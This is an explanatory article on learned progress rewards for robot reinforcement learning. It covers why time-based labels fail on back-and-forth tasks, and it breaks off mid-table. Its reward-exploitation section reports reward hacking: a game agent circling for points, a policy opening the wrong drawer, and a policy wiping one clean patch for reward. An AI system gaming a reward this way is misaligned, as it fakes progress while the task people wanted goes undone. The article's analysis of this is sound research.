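# Learned progress rewards on tasks with back-and-forth motion, and how policies can exploit them

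## Task progress as a reward for robots

A progress reward is a training signal based on how much of a task a robot has completed. In much recent work, a learned model takes camera images and a description of the task, such as "put the peg in the hole", and estimates progress, usually as a number from 0 (not begun) to 1 (complete). A training algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the robot's behavior, so engineers do not have to write a new reward by hand for every task. Learned progress rewards work less well on tasks with back-and-forth motion, such as wiping a table, scrubbing a pan or backing a jammed peg out of a hole, because most of these models learn from recordings whose progress labels only increase.

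### Learning from reward

A robot arm that has to push a peg into a hole follows a *policy*, a learned rule that picks its next movement from camera and joint sensor readings. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries the task many times, a *reward* function assigns a number to each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that movements that led to high rewards become more likely. A recording of one of these attempts is a *rollout*. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person or a scripted controller doing the task, usually successfully.

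*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which the algorithm maximises the expected *return* rather than the reward of any single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return, and the same reward received 200 steps from now adds about 0.13. Discounting therefore favours a policy that seats the peg quickly.

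The simplest faithful reward for this task is 1 when the peg is seated and 0 at every other step, which researchers call a *sparse* reward. It leaves little room for misinterpretation, but learning from it is slow. An arm that starts with near-random movements may make thousands of attempts before it seats the peg. Until then, every attempt earns the same 0, so the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy in one direction over another. Even after a success, the algorithm has to work out which of several hundred movements caused it, a problem called credit assignment. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) kept the success reward and added a term at every step, which was higher when the step looked more like steps from earlier successes than from earlier failures. Fine-tuning of π0, a general-purpose robot policy,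 then converged roughly twice as fast, which gives some idea of how much a sparse reward slows learning.

A reward that gives feedback throughout the attempt is *dense*, and the older way of getting one is to write it by hand. *ConCent* (2026) includes a typical specimen, for pushing a block into a hole, as a baseline for its own method. One term grows as the horizontal distance d between the block and the centre of the hole shrinks:

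A₁ exp(−d / 100 mm) + A₂ exp(−d / 10 mm)

The wide exponential gives guidance from far away, and the narrow one sharpens the alignment at the end. A similar term rewards insertion depth, and another rewards success. An engineer first has to specify the position of the hole, the height at which the block counts as seated, the size and scale of each term, and the threshold for success, then repeat this work for the next task.

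Rewards written by experts can still fail. In a simulated drawer-opening task from the benchmark Meta-World, the expert-written reward favours a short distance between gripper and handle. According to *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026), the gripper can end up pressing against the handle from the outside, which makes the drawer hard to open, and training gets stuck there. Designers usually find and fix such faults by training a policy, watching it and rewriting the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that people in the field sometimes call this loop "graduate student descent". Language models can now write and revise the reward code, often better than people do. But as Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pixels*, the resulting programs generally depend on exact object positions,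 which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

### What a progress estimator receives and returns

A *progress estimator* replaces the hand-written formula with a model that estimates progress from images. Designs vary a good deal, and the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) sorts them by their inputs and outputs.

The simplest estimators receive one frame and the task description. They are fast, which matters if the robot needs a reward at every step, but a single frame doesn't show what came before it, and two frames can look the same at quite different points in a task (*aliasing*). Other estimators receive a short window of recent frames, or every frame since the attempt began. A longer history gives the model more information but makes it harder to run while the robot is moving. A third kind receives a frame from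 before an action and one from after it, and estimates whether the task has moved forward. This suits reinforcement learning well, though Zhang and colleagues note that a chain of local comparisons can accumulate errors and fail to capture progress on the task as a whole.

Actual systems mix these. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a model that takes the instruction, an image of the starting scene, a short visual history and, optionally, a picture of the finished task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reproduces a prompt for using Google's general-purpose Gemini models for a similar task. The model gets the previous and current camera images, the previous progress estimate, a warning that this estimate may be wrong, and a request to guess low when unsure.

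The most common output is a *progress score*, a single number for the current state. Its meaning depends on how it is calibrated. A score of 0.6 might mean that 60% of the work is done, that there is a 60% chance the task is complete, or only that the state resembles a goal picture to some degree. Estimators that compare two frames often return a signed change instead, such as +0.05 or −0.1, and these changes have to be added up to find how far the task has progressed. Others only rank recordings by how much progress they show. Rankings are easier to label than scores because people and models tend to compare more reliably than they grade, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number, so the ranking has to be converted into one later. The survey also counts reward programs written by language models as a form of output.

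### The time-based label

Training an estimator of this kind requires a target for every frame. People can supply targets by marking up videos, but the work is slow and two annotators will often disagree. The usual shortcut is to take a successful demonstration of T frames and label frame t with

p = t / T

A *time-based label* scores each frame by its position in the recording, so in a 200-frame recording of the peg task, frame 50 gets 0.25 and frame 150 gets 0.75. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies these labels to the expert demonstrations in a collection of more than a million recordings, which spans 21 kinds of robot and also includes human videos and failed attempts. The model, Robometer, splits the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, predicts a probability for each, and outputs the probability-weighted average. The labels needed some correction because operators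 in some datasets had left the camera running after the task was over. The team inspected ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

The label takes almost no work to produce, so it scales. It assumes that later frames are closer to completion, which is a decent approximation for a smooth, one-way task such as picking up a cup. It is less reliable for the peg. If the demonstrator spends 150 frames lining the peg up and 50 pushing it in, the label reaches 0.75 before the peg has entered the hole. Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress comes in plateaus and jumps, and *ProcVLM* states most directly that interpolating by time can conflate elapsed time with progress.

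Now suppose the peg jams, and the demonstrator pulls it back, straightens it and tries again. The labels keep rising while the peg retreats. This is arguably correct for that recording, since the retreat was part of completing the task. But a model trained mostly on recordings of pegs going in is unlikely to learn this, because frames of the retreat look much like frames of the approach, which had lower labels.

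Failed attempts pose a separate problem, because t/T is meaningless for a task that nobody finished, and a policy in training mostly fails. Liang and colleagues make some use of failures by also training Robometer to predict which of two recordings shows the task done better. They also imitate the loss of progress by playing parts of successful videos backwards with falling labels, as an earlier system called ReWiND did.

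### What the scores are for

In *online* reinforcement learning, the robot practises and the estimator scores each new attempt. Liang and colleagues started from π0, which succeeded 20% of the time on a real one-stage manipulation task, and trained it further with Robometer supplying both the reward and the signal to stop. After at most 45 minutes of practice, the success rate was 85%. With another reward model, RoboReward, the same policy reached only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the full reward for picking up the wrong object. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the improvement with Robometer was from 4 successes to 17, which is large but was measured on one task. In simulation, training with a version of Robometer took between a quarter and a half as much practice as training with a sparse reward. This was on two tasks the team picked because they can eventually be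 learned from the sparse reward.

*Offline* reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of recordings. The estimator marks which recorded movements helped, and the algorithm learns to prefer those. *Grana* (2026) rewards each short run of movements by the change in the progress score across it. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a similar score. Its value model predicts how many steps remain until success, rescaled to run from −1 up to 0 at completion, and the policy trains on recordings in which each action is tagged by whether it did better than the model predicted. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso for 13 hours straight, and their output per hour more than doubled on some of the hardest tasks. Training also included new practice between rounds and corrections from human operators, so the value model accounts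 for only part of the improvement.

The same scores can serve *imitation learning*, in which a policy copies demonstrations and needs no reward. Even successful demonstrations contain fumbles, so the *Grana* method gives each recorded action a high, intermediate or low weight according to how the score changed during it. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to select the relevant stretches from a collection of unlabelled recordings. Policies that copied those stretches succeeded, on average, 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best competing selection.

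A progress score used only for monitoring can be less reliable than one used as a reward, because no policy learns from it. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a commercial Google model that follows a robot's video feed so that the robot can retry a failed step without starting over. Google's evaluation sorted frames into five progress brackets of 20 percentage points each. The model outperformed the competing models Google tested, but it chose the right bracket only 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

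In their survey, Zhang and colleagues trace the field from a 2017 method that learned rewards from visual features of demonstrations, through work in 2021 that used time within a demonstration as a stand-in for closeness to the goal, to a rapid increase in research from 2023 onwards. Researchers first tried off-the-shelf models that measure how well an image matches a sentence, and then had language models write reward code or rank pairs of images. Since 2025 the focus has shifted to large vision-language models trained specifically to judge progress. Their training sets have grown from about 300,000 recordings for VLAC in 2025 to over a million for Robometer in 2026. Zhang and colleagues complain that methods with similar names often solve different problems and report results that can't be compared.

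### Reward exploitation

*Reward exploitation*, or reward hacking, is behaviour that earns high reward from an imperfect reward function without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the agent need not "know" that anything is wrong; it is maximising the feedback it gets. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). A program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

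Those points were a hand-made proxy for progress around the course. A learned estimator is also a proxy, but its errors are harder to list in advance. *RARM* (2026) describes the typical error, in which an attempt looks nearly complete but is physically wrong. In *CriticHack* (2026), a policy was trained to open a particular drawer, with Robometer as the reward model. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened a different drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own completion signal increased only the success rate, which suggests that the reward model caused the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

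On tasks with back-and-forth motion, a progress reward may reinforce motion that achieves nothing. *APEX* (2026), on humanoid robots that climb onto high platforms, warns that a policy can move backward and forward to exploit a reward for improving on the previous step. Similarly, a robot with a sponge could wipe one clean patch for the whole episode and collect reward on every stroke without removing any dirt.

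A progress reward may also penalize motion that the task needs. *Grana* treats a fall in the progress score as a setback, which is right when the robot drops an object. But the robot has to pull a jammed peg out before it can insert it. If the score falls as the peg comes out, the robot loses reward for the one movement that would free the peg, and it can learn to keep pushing.

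## Why repeated and reversed motions confuse a progress estimator

A model trained on time-based labels can lower its score when a jammed peg comes out of its hole, even though the labels keep rising. It can also give the first and last wipes of a board nearly the same score. Both errors come from aliasing, where frames look alike but have different labels, and training blends those labels.

### Look-alike frames get the average label

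Most progress estimators learn by regression. The loss that Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, use is typical. For every frame of a demonstration, it adds the squared difference between the model's output and t/T. Suppose that n training frames look identical to the model and have labels y₁ to yₙ. The model has to give all of them one output, c, and its loss on them is

L(c) = (c − y₁)² + (c − y₂)² + … + (c − yₙ)²

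This is smallest when c equals ȳ, the average of the n labels. Rewriting the loss shows how much error remains:

L(c) = n(c − ȳ)² + [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (yₙ − ȳ)²]

Training can bring the first term to zero, but more training or a larger network can't reduce the bracketed term, because it doesn't contain c. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general claim that when progress depends on something missing from the current frame, every estimator that receives only that frame and the instruction has a minimum error, whatever its capacity.

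Some models treat t/T as a probability and train with cross-entropy, a loss more common in classification. The best output for a group of identical frames is still their mean label ȳ, so switching between the two losses makes no difference.

Real frames never match pixel for pixel, so a large network could distinguish two otherwise identical moments in a training video by memorising a shadow or a crease in a sleeve. That would lower the training loss, but it would not improve the score when the robot practises, because the shadow will fall somewhere else.

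The average also depends on how often each view occurs, which explains the falling score for the peg. In the clean demonstration from the previous section, the peg reaches the mouth of the hole at a label of 0.75 and is halfway in at 0.875. Suppose there is one jammed recording for every nine clean ones, and in it the peg reaches the mouth at 0.4, sticks halfway in at 0.5, returns to the mouth at 0.6 and passes the halfway point again at 0.9. A single-frame estimator trained on one frame from each of these moments in every recording learns a score of about 0.84 for a peg halfway in and 0.70 for a peg at the mouth. Backing the peg out to the mouth therefore lowers the score by about 0.14, although the labels in the jammed recording rise during the retreat.

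More recordings of jams would not fix this. If every demonstration followed the jammed pattern, the two scores would be 0.70 and 0.50, and the drop would grow to 0.20. The estimator needs to detect whether the peg is going in for the first time or coming back out, and a single frame may not show this.

### Four strokes across a board

Repeated motion causes a larger error. Suppose a robot wipes a whiteboard with four equal strokes, each from the left edge to the right edge and back. The recording has 400 frames, 100 per stroke, and each stroke removes a quarter of the dirt at a steady rate. The dirt is too faint for the camera to detect. The label t/T is correct for every frame because progress rises evenly with time.

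The sponge passes the middle of the board eight times, with these labels:

| Stroke | On the way out | On the way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.4375 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.6875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0.9375 |
| Average | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |

An estimator that receives one still frame can't tell the eight apart, so it learns their average, 0.5. The average is the same elsewhere on the board because, further to the right, the outward passes come later and the return passes come earlier by the same amount. The estimator therefore outputs 0.5 for every frame.

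Now add the direction of motion, which two consecutive frames would reveal. The outward and return passes become distinguishable, but each still occurs in four different strokes. If s is the fraction of the current stroke that the sponge has completed, the best output is

0.375 + s/4

The score rises from 0.375 to 0.625 during each stroke and drops back to 0.375 when the next one begins, so its plot over the whole recording is a sawtooth with four identical teeth. The score is 0.375 too high at the start of the task and 0.375 too low at the end.

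This sawtooth curve is hardly more accurate than a flat line, though it looks more like progress and could pass for a good estimate on a short clip. Both are wrong by 0.25 on average, and the mean squared error falls only from 0.083 for the flat line to 0.078 for the sawtooth. Almost all of the error comes from not knowing which stroke is under way, and knowing the direction doesn't help with that. With n strokes, the sawtooth runs from (n − 1)/2n to (n + 1)/2n, so at ten strokes it varies only between 0.45 and 0.55.

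A window of recent frames gives the same result unless it includes an event that happened only once, such as the robot picking up the sponge. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe the equivalent problem when a robot has to pick and place several objects. The first and second picks can look nearly identical, and a model without memory may give them similar scores even though one object is already in place by the second pick.

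Visible dirt would remove the ambiguity. When the sponge is at the middle of the board, 94% of the dirt remains on the first outward pass, 81% on the first return and 6% on the last return. The eight frames now look different, so even a single-frame estimator can learn the right score for each instead of averaging their labels. Repetition doesn't confuse the estimator as long as the task leaves a lasting change that the camera can detect and the arm doesn't cover.

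Visible dirt would also help when demonstrators need different numbers of strokes. Suppose one demonstrator cleans the board in four strokes and another needs six. After three strokes, the first recording is labeled 0.75 and the second 0.5. An estimator that only counted strokes, even perfectly, would output the average, 0.625, for both, but the amount of dirt left on the two boards would show the difference.

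### A test with mirrored demonstrations

In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built aliasing into a training set. Their system, TempoWAM, works alongside a world action model, a policy that predicts a batch of upcoming actions and how the scene will change. A small monitor estimates the progress the robot would reach by executing the next few actions in the batch. If the gain is too small, the robot discards the remaining actions and plans again. The monitor is trained on time-based labels with a cross-entropy loss, so the averaging argument applies to it.

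The test used demonstrations of a short, easy task that involves taking drinks. The monitor normally works well on this task. In 30 trials on a real robot, success stayed at 90% while the average number of planning calls fell from 32.7 to 23.9. Ye and colleagues reversed each demonstration in time and joined the reversed copy to the end of the original, so the new recordings show the robot completing the task and then undoing it. Every frame appears twice, at fractions τ and 1 − τ of the recording, so its two labels average 0.5. For example, a frame labeled 0.2 appears again with the label 0.8.

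After training on these recordings, the monitor's predictions had no clear structure and no correlation with the labels. This is worse than the constant 0.5 expected from a single-frame model that averages the labels. Unlike a single-frame model, the monitor carries a recurrent state from step to step and receives its own previous estimate as an input. Errors in that estimate may have affected later ones, though the test can't confirm this.

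The failure is more surprising because the monitor also receives the step index, the number of the current decision within the attempt. Ye and colleagues point out that because the labels rise with time, a monitor that used only the step index and not the camera images would have fitted the mirrored recordings perfectly. They attribute the monitor's failure to learn this to the contradictory images dominating training.

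They take this as a good sign for ordinary tasks, because it suggests that the monitor bases its estimates on the scene. That is reasonable, since a pure step counter would report steady progress for a robot that was standing still. The ReWiND model marks the position of only the first frame to prevent this kind of shortcut. But the result also shows that a model may not use an input that could in principle resolve the ambiguity. The result comes from one task and one small network, with about 2.3 million parameters, so a different design or training method might have learned to use the count.

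Ye and colleagues conclude from the test that time-based labels are valid exactly when the scene at each point in a demonstration can be distinguished from the scene at every other point. They report that all the tasks in their main experiments meet this condition, while periodic and symmetric tasks do not. For the latter, they suggest labelling each phase separately from 0 to 1, or labelling by the meaning of what has happened, but leave both to future work.

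Taken literally, the condition is too strict. A robot that pauses for ten frames produces ten indistinguishable scenes, but in a 400-frame recording their labels differ by less than 0.025, so averaging them does little harm. The harm depends on how far apart the labels of look-alike frames are. Labels that satisfy the condition can be learned, but they may still be wrong. The clean peg demonstration satisfies it, although its labels give too much credit for lining the peg up.

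In the second half of a mirrored recording, the robot undoes its work, so true progress rises to 1 and then falls back to 0. The t/T labels are therefore wrong, and correcting them would fix the problem. Both appearances of a frame would then have the same label, which would make the labels easy to learn from single frames. On the whiteboard, t/T is already correct, but relabelling single frames can't help because the image lacks the information needed to predict the label.

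### Other designs with the same fault

An estimator could express uncertainty by predicting a range of progress values. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that takes the first frame, the current frame and a goal frame, and predicts the mean and spread of a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution over progress. It uses this form partly because real videos contain repetitive stretches, where the model can predict a wide spread. When the sponge is at the middle of the whiteboard, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The first and goal frames don't help narrow the estimate, since both show the sponge at the left edge of an apparently clean board.

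The wide spread is a useful warning, but a single peak can't represent eight separate possibilities. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes progress is linear and has one most likely value, which they say makes it unsuitable for tasks with cyclic observations. They suggest predicting several peaks instead. That would represent the ambiguity, but something would still have to select the right peak, and in the whiteboard example the current frame doesn't show which one that is.

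The output step can also discard the extra peaks, as Robometer's does when it averages over its ten progress bins. For the sponge at the middle of the board, an ideal single-frame model of this type would spread its probability equally over eight of the ten bins, and the average would again be 0.5. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that averaging two distinct possible stages can produce a value that corresponds to neither.

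Instead of using regression, another approach matches the robot's recent frames to the most similar moment in one reference video and uses that moment's timestamp as the progress score. Aliasing makes this score jump. A clip of the sponge moving right across the middle of the board matches four moments in the reference equally well, at 0.0625, 0.3125, 0.5625 and 0.8125, so a slight change in lighting could switch the score from one to another. *RARM*, which uses this kind of matching, lists repetitive and cyclic tasks among its limitations for this reason.

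Comparing frames from before and after an action might seem safer, because the model only has to judge the change. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a model, VLAC, mainly on videos of people and robots doing tasks. For frame i and a frame Δt later in a recording of T frames, the training target is

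c = Δt / (T − i)

This is the share of the remaining recording that the step covers. From frame 100 to frame 200 of a 400-frame recording, it is 100/300, or 0.33. If the second frame is the earlier one, Δt is negative and so is the target. To turn the comparisons into a running score v, Zhai and colleagues use the rule

new v = v + c(1 − v)

At frame 100 of a demonstration, v is 0.25, and adding 0.33 of the remaining 0.75 gives 0.5, which is t/T for frame 200. The relative target is therefore the time-based label in another form and rests on the same assumption, which Zhai and colleagues state explicitly. They treat progress as positively correlated with time in recordings of successful and efficient work.

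They also recognise that the assumption fails when nothing is happening, so they set the target to zero if two frames differ by less than 1% in their pixels. This correction is sensible for a robot that has paused. But a complete stroke on the whiteboard returns the sponge to the left edge, and because the dirt is invisible, the frames before and after the stroke are nearly identical. The correction therefore labels the whole stroke as no progress, and it would do the same for all four strokes together.

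Comparing closer frames doesn't solve the problem, because VLAC trains on each pair in both orders. When the sponge moves slightly to the right on an outward pass, the target is positive. A return pass with the frames swapped shows the same movement, but the target is negative. The model's prediction has to fall between the two targets, and neither sign depends on how much dirt is gone.

The target has worked well on other tasks. With VLAC supplying the reward, success on four real manipulation tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. *Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later adopted the target for a robot with two dexterous hands and negated it for segments of failed recordings. Training the policy on the resulting scores raised average success across a task involving a phone and a multi-finger grasping task from 65% to 72.5%, with 20 trials per task.

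One result from Motus2 is evidence to the contrary. On a successful attempt to screw in a light bulb, which usually takes repeated turning, the score rose from 0.34 to about 0.81. This is a single plotted success. The model also receives earlier frames, and a bulb sinks visibly into its socket as it turns, so the task may have the lasting visible change that the whiteboard lacks.

### Trained models on repetitive tasks

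The idealised whiteboard example leaves out inputs and background knowledge that trained models have. The best direct evidence on how these models behave comes from *ProgressCompass*, in which Zhang and colleagues ran five existing models on 120 recordings of 24 robot manipulation tasks where the current frame doesn't determine progress. They distinguish two kinds of look-alike frames in repetitive tasks. Some come from different repetitions, such as the same pass in two different strokes. Others come from within one repetition, such as the moments just before and just after the robot puts down a block.

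In one recording, a robot presses the same button eight times. A correct score would rise with each press, but the model gave all eight presses nearly the same value, which is roughly the result expected from averaging.

Across the whole set, the models' average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A constant guess of 50 is wrong by 25 points on average if true progress is spread evenly over the scale, so VLAC (24.4) and Robometer (25.4) were about as far off as that guess. Their scores still had some use because, unlike a constant, they tended to rise over the recording. Some of the five models had access to the entire history and still made large errors, so access to past frames isn't enough by itself.

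These figures don't measure the effect of repetition alone, because some of the tasks depend on remembering where an object came from or following a fixed order of steps. Zhang and colleagues also chose every task by hand because it needed such information, so we can infer little from the errors about how often the problem arises in ordinary robot work.

A scrubbing example from *ReWiND* is harder to interpret. A two-armed robot picked up a sponge, handed it from one arm to the other and scrubbed a plate. The demonstration succeeded, but the model's score tracked it poorly. Scrubbing is the sort of motion that should cause aliasing, but this example doesn't prove that aliasing was the cause.

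*ReWiND* instead attributes the failure to a partly hidden sponge, poor camera viewpoints, and the lack of two-armed robots in Open-X, the public collection of robot recordings that supplied much of the training data. Repetition isn't among the listed causes, but it may still have contributed, since a hidden sponge and a poor viewpoint remove the details that would distinguish one stroke from another. However, a model that had never learned to interpret two-armed scenes could fail in the same way on a task without repetition. A score that rose and fell once per stroke, in a recording with the sponge and plate in full view, would be much stronger evidence of aliasing.

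## Telling a needed reversal from a real setback

A progress score should fall when a robot loses progress, for example by dropping a block while building a tower. An estimator whose score could only rise would avoid penalising the withdrawal of a jammed peg, but it would also fail to penalise the dropped block. The estimator has to learn which backward movements lose progress, because the direction of movement alone does not reliably distinguish them.

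### Four cases

| Case | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A sponge returns to the left edge of a whiteboard before its third stroke | Keep rising at the rate the dirt comes off |
| Needed reversal | A robot backs a jammed peg out of its hole to straighten it | Fall when the peg jams, then rise as it comes out |
| Setback | A marker slips from the gripper on the way to a pen holder | Fall at once and stay down until the robot holds the marker again |
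| Failed attempt and retry | A gripper closes on air beside a cup, opens and tries again | Stay level, or dip slightly, until a grasp succeeds |

In the entry for the jammed peg, the score should rise even though the peg is moving away from its goal, because withdrawing it reduces the remaining work. Suppose the robot needs 20 steps to withdraw the peg, 10 to straighten it and 40 to insert it. While the peg is stuck, 70 steps remain, and once it is out, 50 remain. The setback happened earlier, when the robot pushed the peg in crooked and increased the remaining steps from 50 to 70. A score based on remaining work therefore falls on the way in and rises on the way out, while a score based on depth does the opposite. The value model in π\*0.6 predicts the number of steps until success, which is the right quantity for this case, but it can predict that number accurately only if it can distinguish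 a jammed peg from one that is going in well.

People don't always score a reversal this way. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), people rated progress through robot demonstrations, and their ratings showed when the robot backtracked. In one demonstration, the arm returned to its starting position between the fourth and fifth steps, then completed the task. The ratings evidently dropped during the return, even though the successful retry started from there. Human labels therefore also need an agreed definition of progress.

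Some existing models can detect obvious setbacks. Liang and colleagues show a robot carrying a marker towards a pen holder and dropping it. Robometer's score rises during the approach and falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stays high. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives similar examples for another reward model, Robo-Dopamine, whose score drops sharply when a robot lets go of a block or jumbles some tissues. These are selected examples, and a dropped object is a fairly easy case because it ends up somewhere the camera can see.

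Researchers disagree about whether a failed attempt counts as a setback. The annotation rules in *Event2Reward* count a missed grasp as a setback only if the robot was already holding the object, because otherwise no progress has been lost. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains its model's progress estimate to dip around the failed attempt and recover afterwards. A small dip is right if progress is measured by the number of steps remaining, since the gripper has to open and back off before it can try again. The dip also helps with the paper's goal of finding the bad actions in a demonstration so that a policy doesn't copy them.

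### The cost of a wrong fall

Xu and colleagues describe the harm to a robot with a jammed peg as a limitation of their method, FLORA. FLORA tracks 3D points on the gripper, the peg and the hole, and a short program uses them to compute a progress score. A language model writes the program, and an optimiser tunes its constants on five demonstrations.

FLORA adds two terms to the success reward. The shaping term is the change in the score from one step to the next. The milestone term gives a bonus the first time the score passes each of several evenly spaced thresholds, so a failure late in the attempt doesn't cancel the credit for earlier work.

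In the earlier jam example, a peg halfway in scores 0.84 and a peg at the mouth of the hole scores 0.70. When the robot withdraws the peg, the shaping term subtracts about 0.14, and the milestone term adds nothing because it rewards only new highs. When the robot reinserts the straightened peg, the shaping term returns the 0.14, but the milestone term gives no further reward for thresholds passed before the jam. A robot that keeps pushing loses very little at each step. Xu and colleagues conclude that the combined reward discourages the best recovery.

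The paper also proves that its two terms leave the best policy unchanged, so the penalty can't make pushing better than withdrawing over a whole attempt. But the penalty still harms learning, because a robot that tries a withdrawal for the first time is penalized immediately and may abandon the movement before it discovers that a straightened peg goes in.

How often this happens in practice is unclear. On a real peg task with millimetre tolerances, FLORA's policy succeeded in 20 of 20 trials after 20 minutes of training, compared with 5 for a policy trained with ReWiND's reward and none for one trained with only a success reward. Either jams were rare or the robot learned to deal with them despite the penalty.

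FLORA also did best at unscrewing a light bulb, which takes several turns. After an hour, the policy trained with FLORA succeeded in 9 of 20 trials, while the other two rewards never produced a success. The bulb's changing height may have helped, as it may have for Motus2, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from FLORA's other advantages.

One of FLORA's ablations shows why estimators need examples of lost progress. Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network trained only on the same five successful demonstrations. The network's scores correlated with time slightly better than the program's (0.99 versus 0.97), but they were much worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random attempts. Their correlation with the correct order was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program.

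### Playing successful videos backwards

ReWiND (Zhang et al.) creates examples of lost progress from successful recordings. For each recording, it picks a random frame i and a random length k. It keeps frames 1 to i, discards the rest, and then appends the k frames before i in reverse order. Each frame keeps the progress label of its original position. In a 200-frame recording with i = 120 and k = 40, the labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.4.

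If R is the model's output after all the frames it has received so far, the loss on such a clip is

[R(o₁ … oₜ) − t/T]², summed over t = 1 to i,

plus

[R(o₁ … oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁ … oᵢ₋ₜ) − (i − t)/T]², summed over t = 1 to k

The first sum is the usual time-based loss. The second trains the score to fall as the video runs backwards. If the reversal starts just after a robot has grasped a cup, the clip looks roughly like the robot grasping the cup and then losing it. The method needs no recordings of failures and no extra labels, so it works on any existing collection of demonstrations.

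Removing rewinding made the model clearly worse at judging failures. Zhang and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks that were absent from the training data, and checked whether the model's average rewards ranked them in that order. Without rewinding, the correlation with the correct order fell from 0.82 to 0.56, and the average gap in reward between adjacent levels of success shrank from 0.41 to 0.27. On the training demonstrations, both versions' scores correlated perfectly with time, so a test on successful recordings alone could have missed the difference.

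Policies trained with the full system had a 79% success rate on eight new tasks in the Meta-World simulator, about twice that of the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while the competing model's reward raised it only from 8% to 10%. These gains come from the whole system, which also includes reworded instructions and a large set of outside robot data. The real tasks were separating cups, folding a towel, opening a bin, and putting objects on a plate and in a box. None requires repeated strokes or freeing a jammed object.

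Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound videos are physically impossible and argue that these do no harm because the robot will never produce such a sequence. That is reasonable for impossible videos, but a rewound video can also show a possible sequence with a different meaning.

A clean peg insertion played backwards shows the peg sliding out of the hole, with labels that fall from 0.875 to 0.75. A video of a robot freeing a jammed peg looks very similar, but in the jammed recording from the previous section the labels rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Rewinding can turn every clean insertion into examples where withdrawal is labeled as lost progress, and these would easily outnumber the recoveries.

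On the four-stroke whiteboard, two identical videos get conflicting labels. By frame 50 the sponge has reached the right edge and the label is 0.125. In the real recording, the sponge then moves back to the left edge while the label rises to 0.25. If a rewind starts at frame 50, the sponge makes the same movement while the label falls towards 0. The dirt is invisible, so the videos match from the first frame, and even a model with a perfect memory of the attempt would have to predict a value between the two labels.

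With such regular strokes, few rewinds would start close enough to an edge to pass for a real turn, so correct labels would outnumber wrong ones. Real scrubbing is less regular, and if a demonstrator turns the sponge at many different points, a rewind from almost any frame looks like one more stroke. This effect is inferred from the labels, not measured. ReWiND's poor scores on the plate-scrubbing demonstration are consistent with it but don't prove it.

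Robometer faces the same risk because it also learns from rewound clips. Liang and colleagues even train it to rank the forward version of a clip above the rewound one.

### Comparing the moments around a retry

ReTVL, the method of Qin and colleagues, learns from the fumbles in human demonstrations and needs very little labelling. Annotators mark only the start of the correction in each retry. They don't have to mark when the mistake began or when the recovery was complete, because they would probably disagree about both.

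The method then defines three short windows, before the mark, around it and after it. Training draws pairs of moments from these windows. A moment before the mistake should score higher than one near the mark, and so should a moment after the correction has begun. For a pair in which V₊ is the score that should be higher and V₋ the one that should be lower, the loss is

−w log σ((V₊ − V₋) / c)

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to a gap. The weight w shrinks as the higher-scoring moment gets further from the mark, because distant moments are less certain to belong to the retry. The loss pushes the two scores apart in the right order without specifying how far. Frames outside the windows keep their time-based labels, which fix the overall scale.

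Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL on a real robot arm that picked up a spoon, stacked blocks, folded a towel and opened a drawer. They trained on 30 annotated recordings per task and evaluated on 20 others. The alternatives included TOPReward, which uses a general vision-language model's confidence that the task is complete, and RECAP-Value, their version of the value model in π\*0.6. They also trained a variant of ReTVL without comparisons, using ordinary progress labels with a dip added at each retry.

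| Model | Before the mistake scored above the retry | After the correction scored above the retry | Correlation with time on clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.329 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Robometer | 0.086 | 0.828 | 0.994 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.296 | 0.854 | 0.985 |
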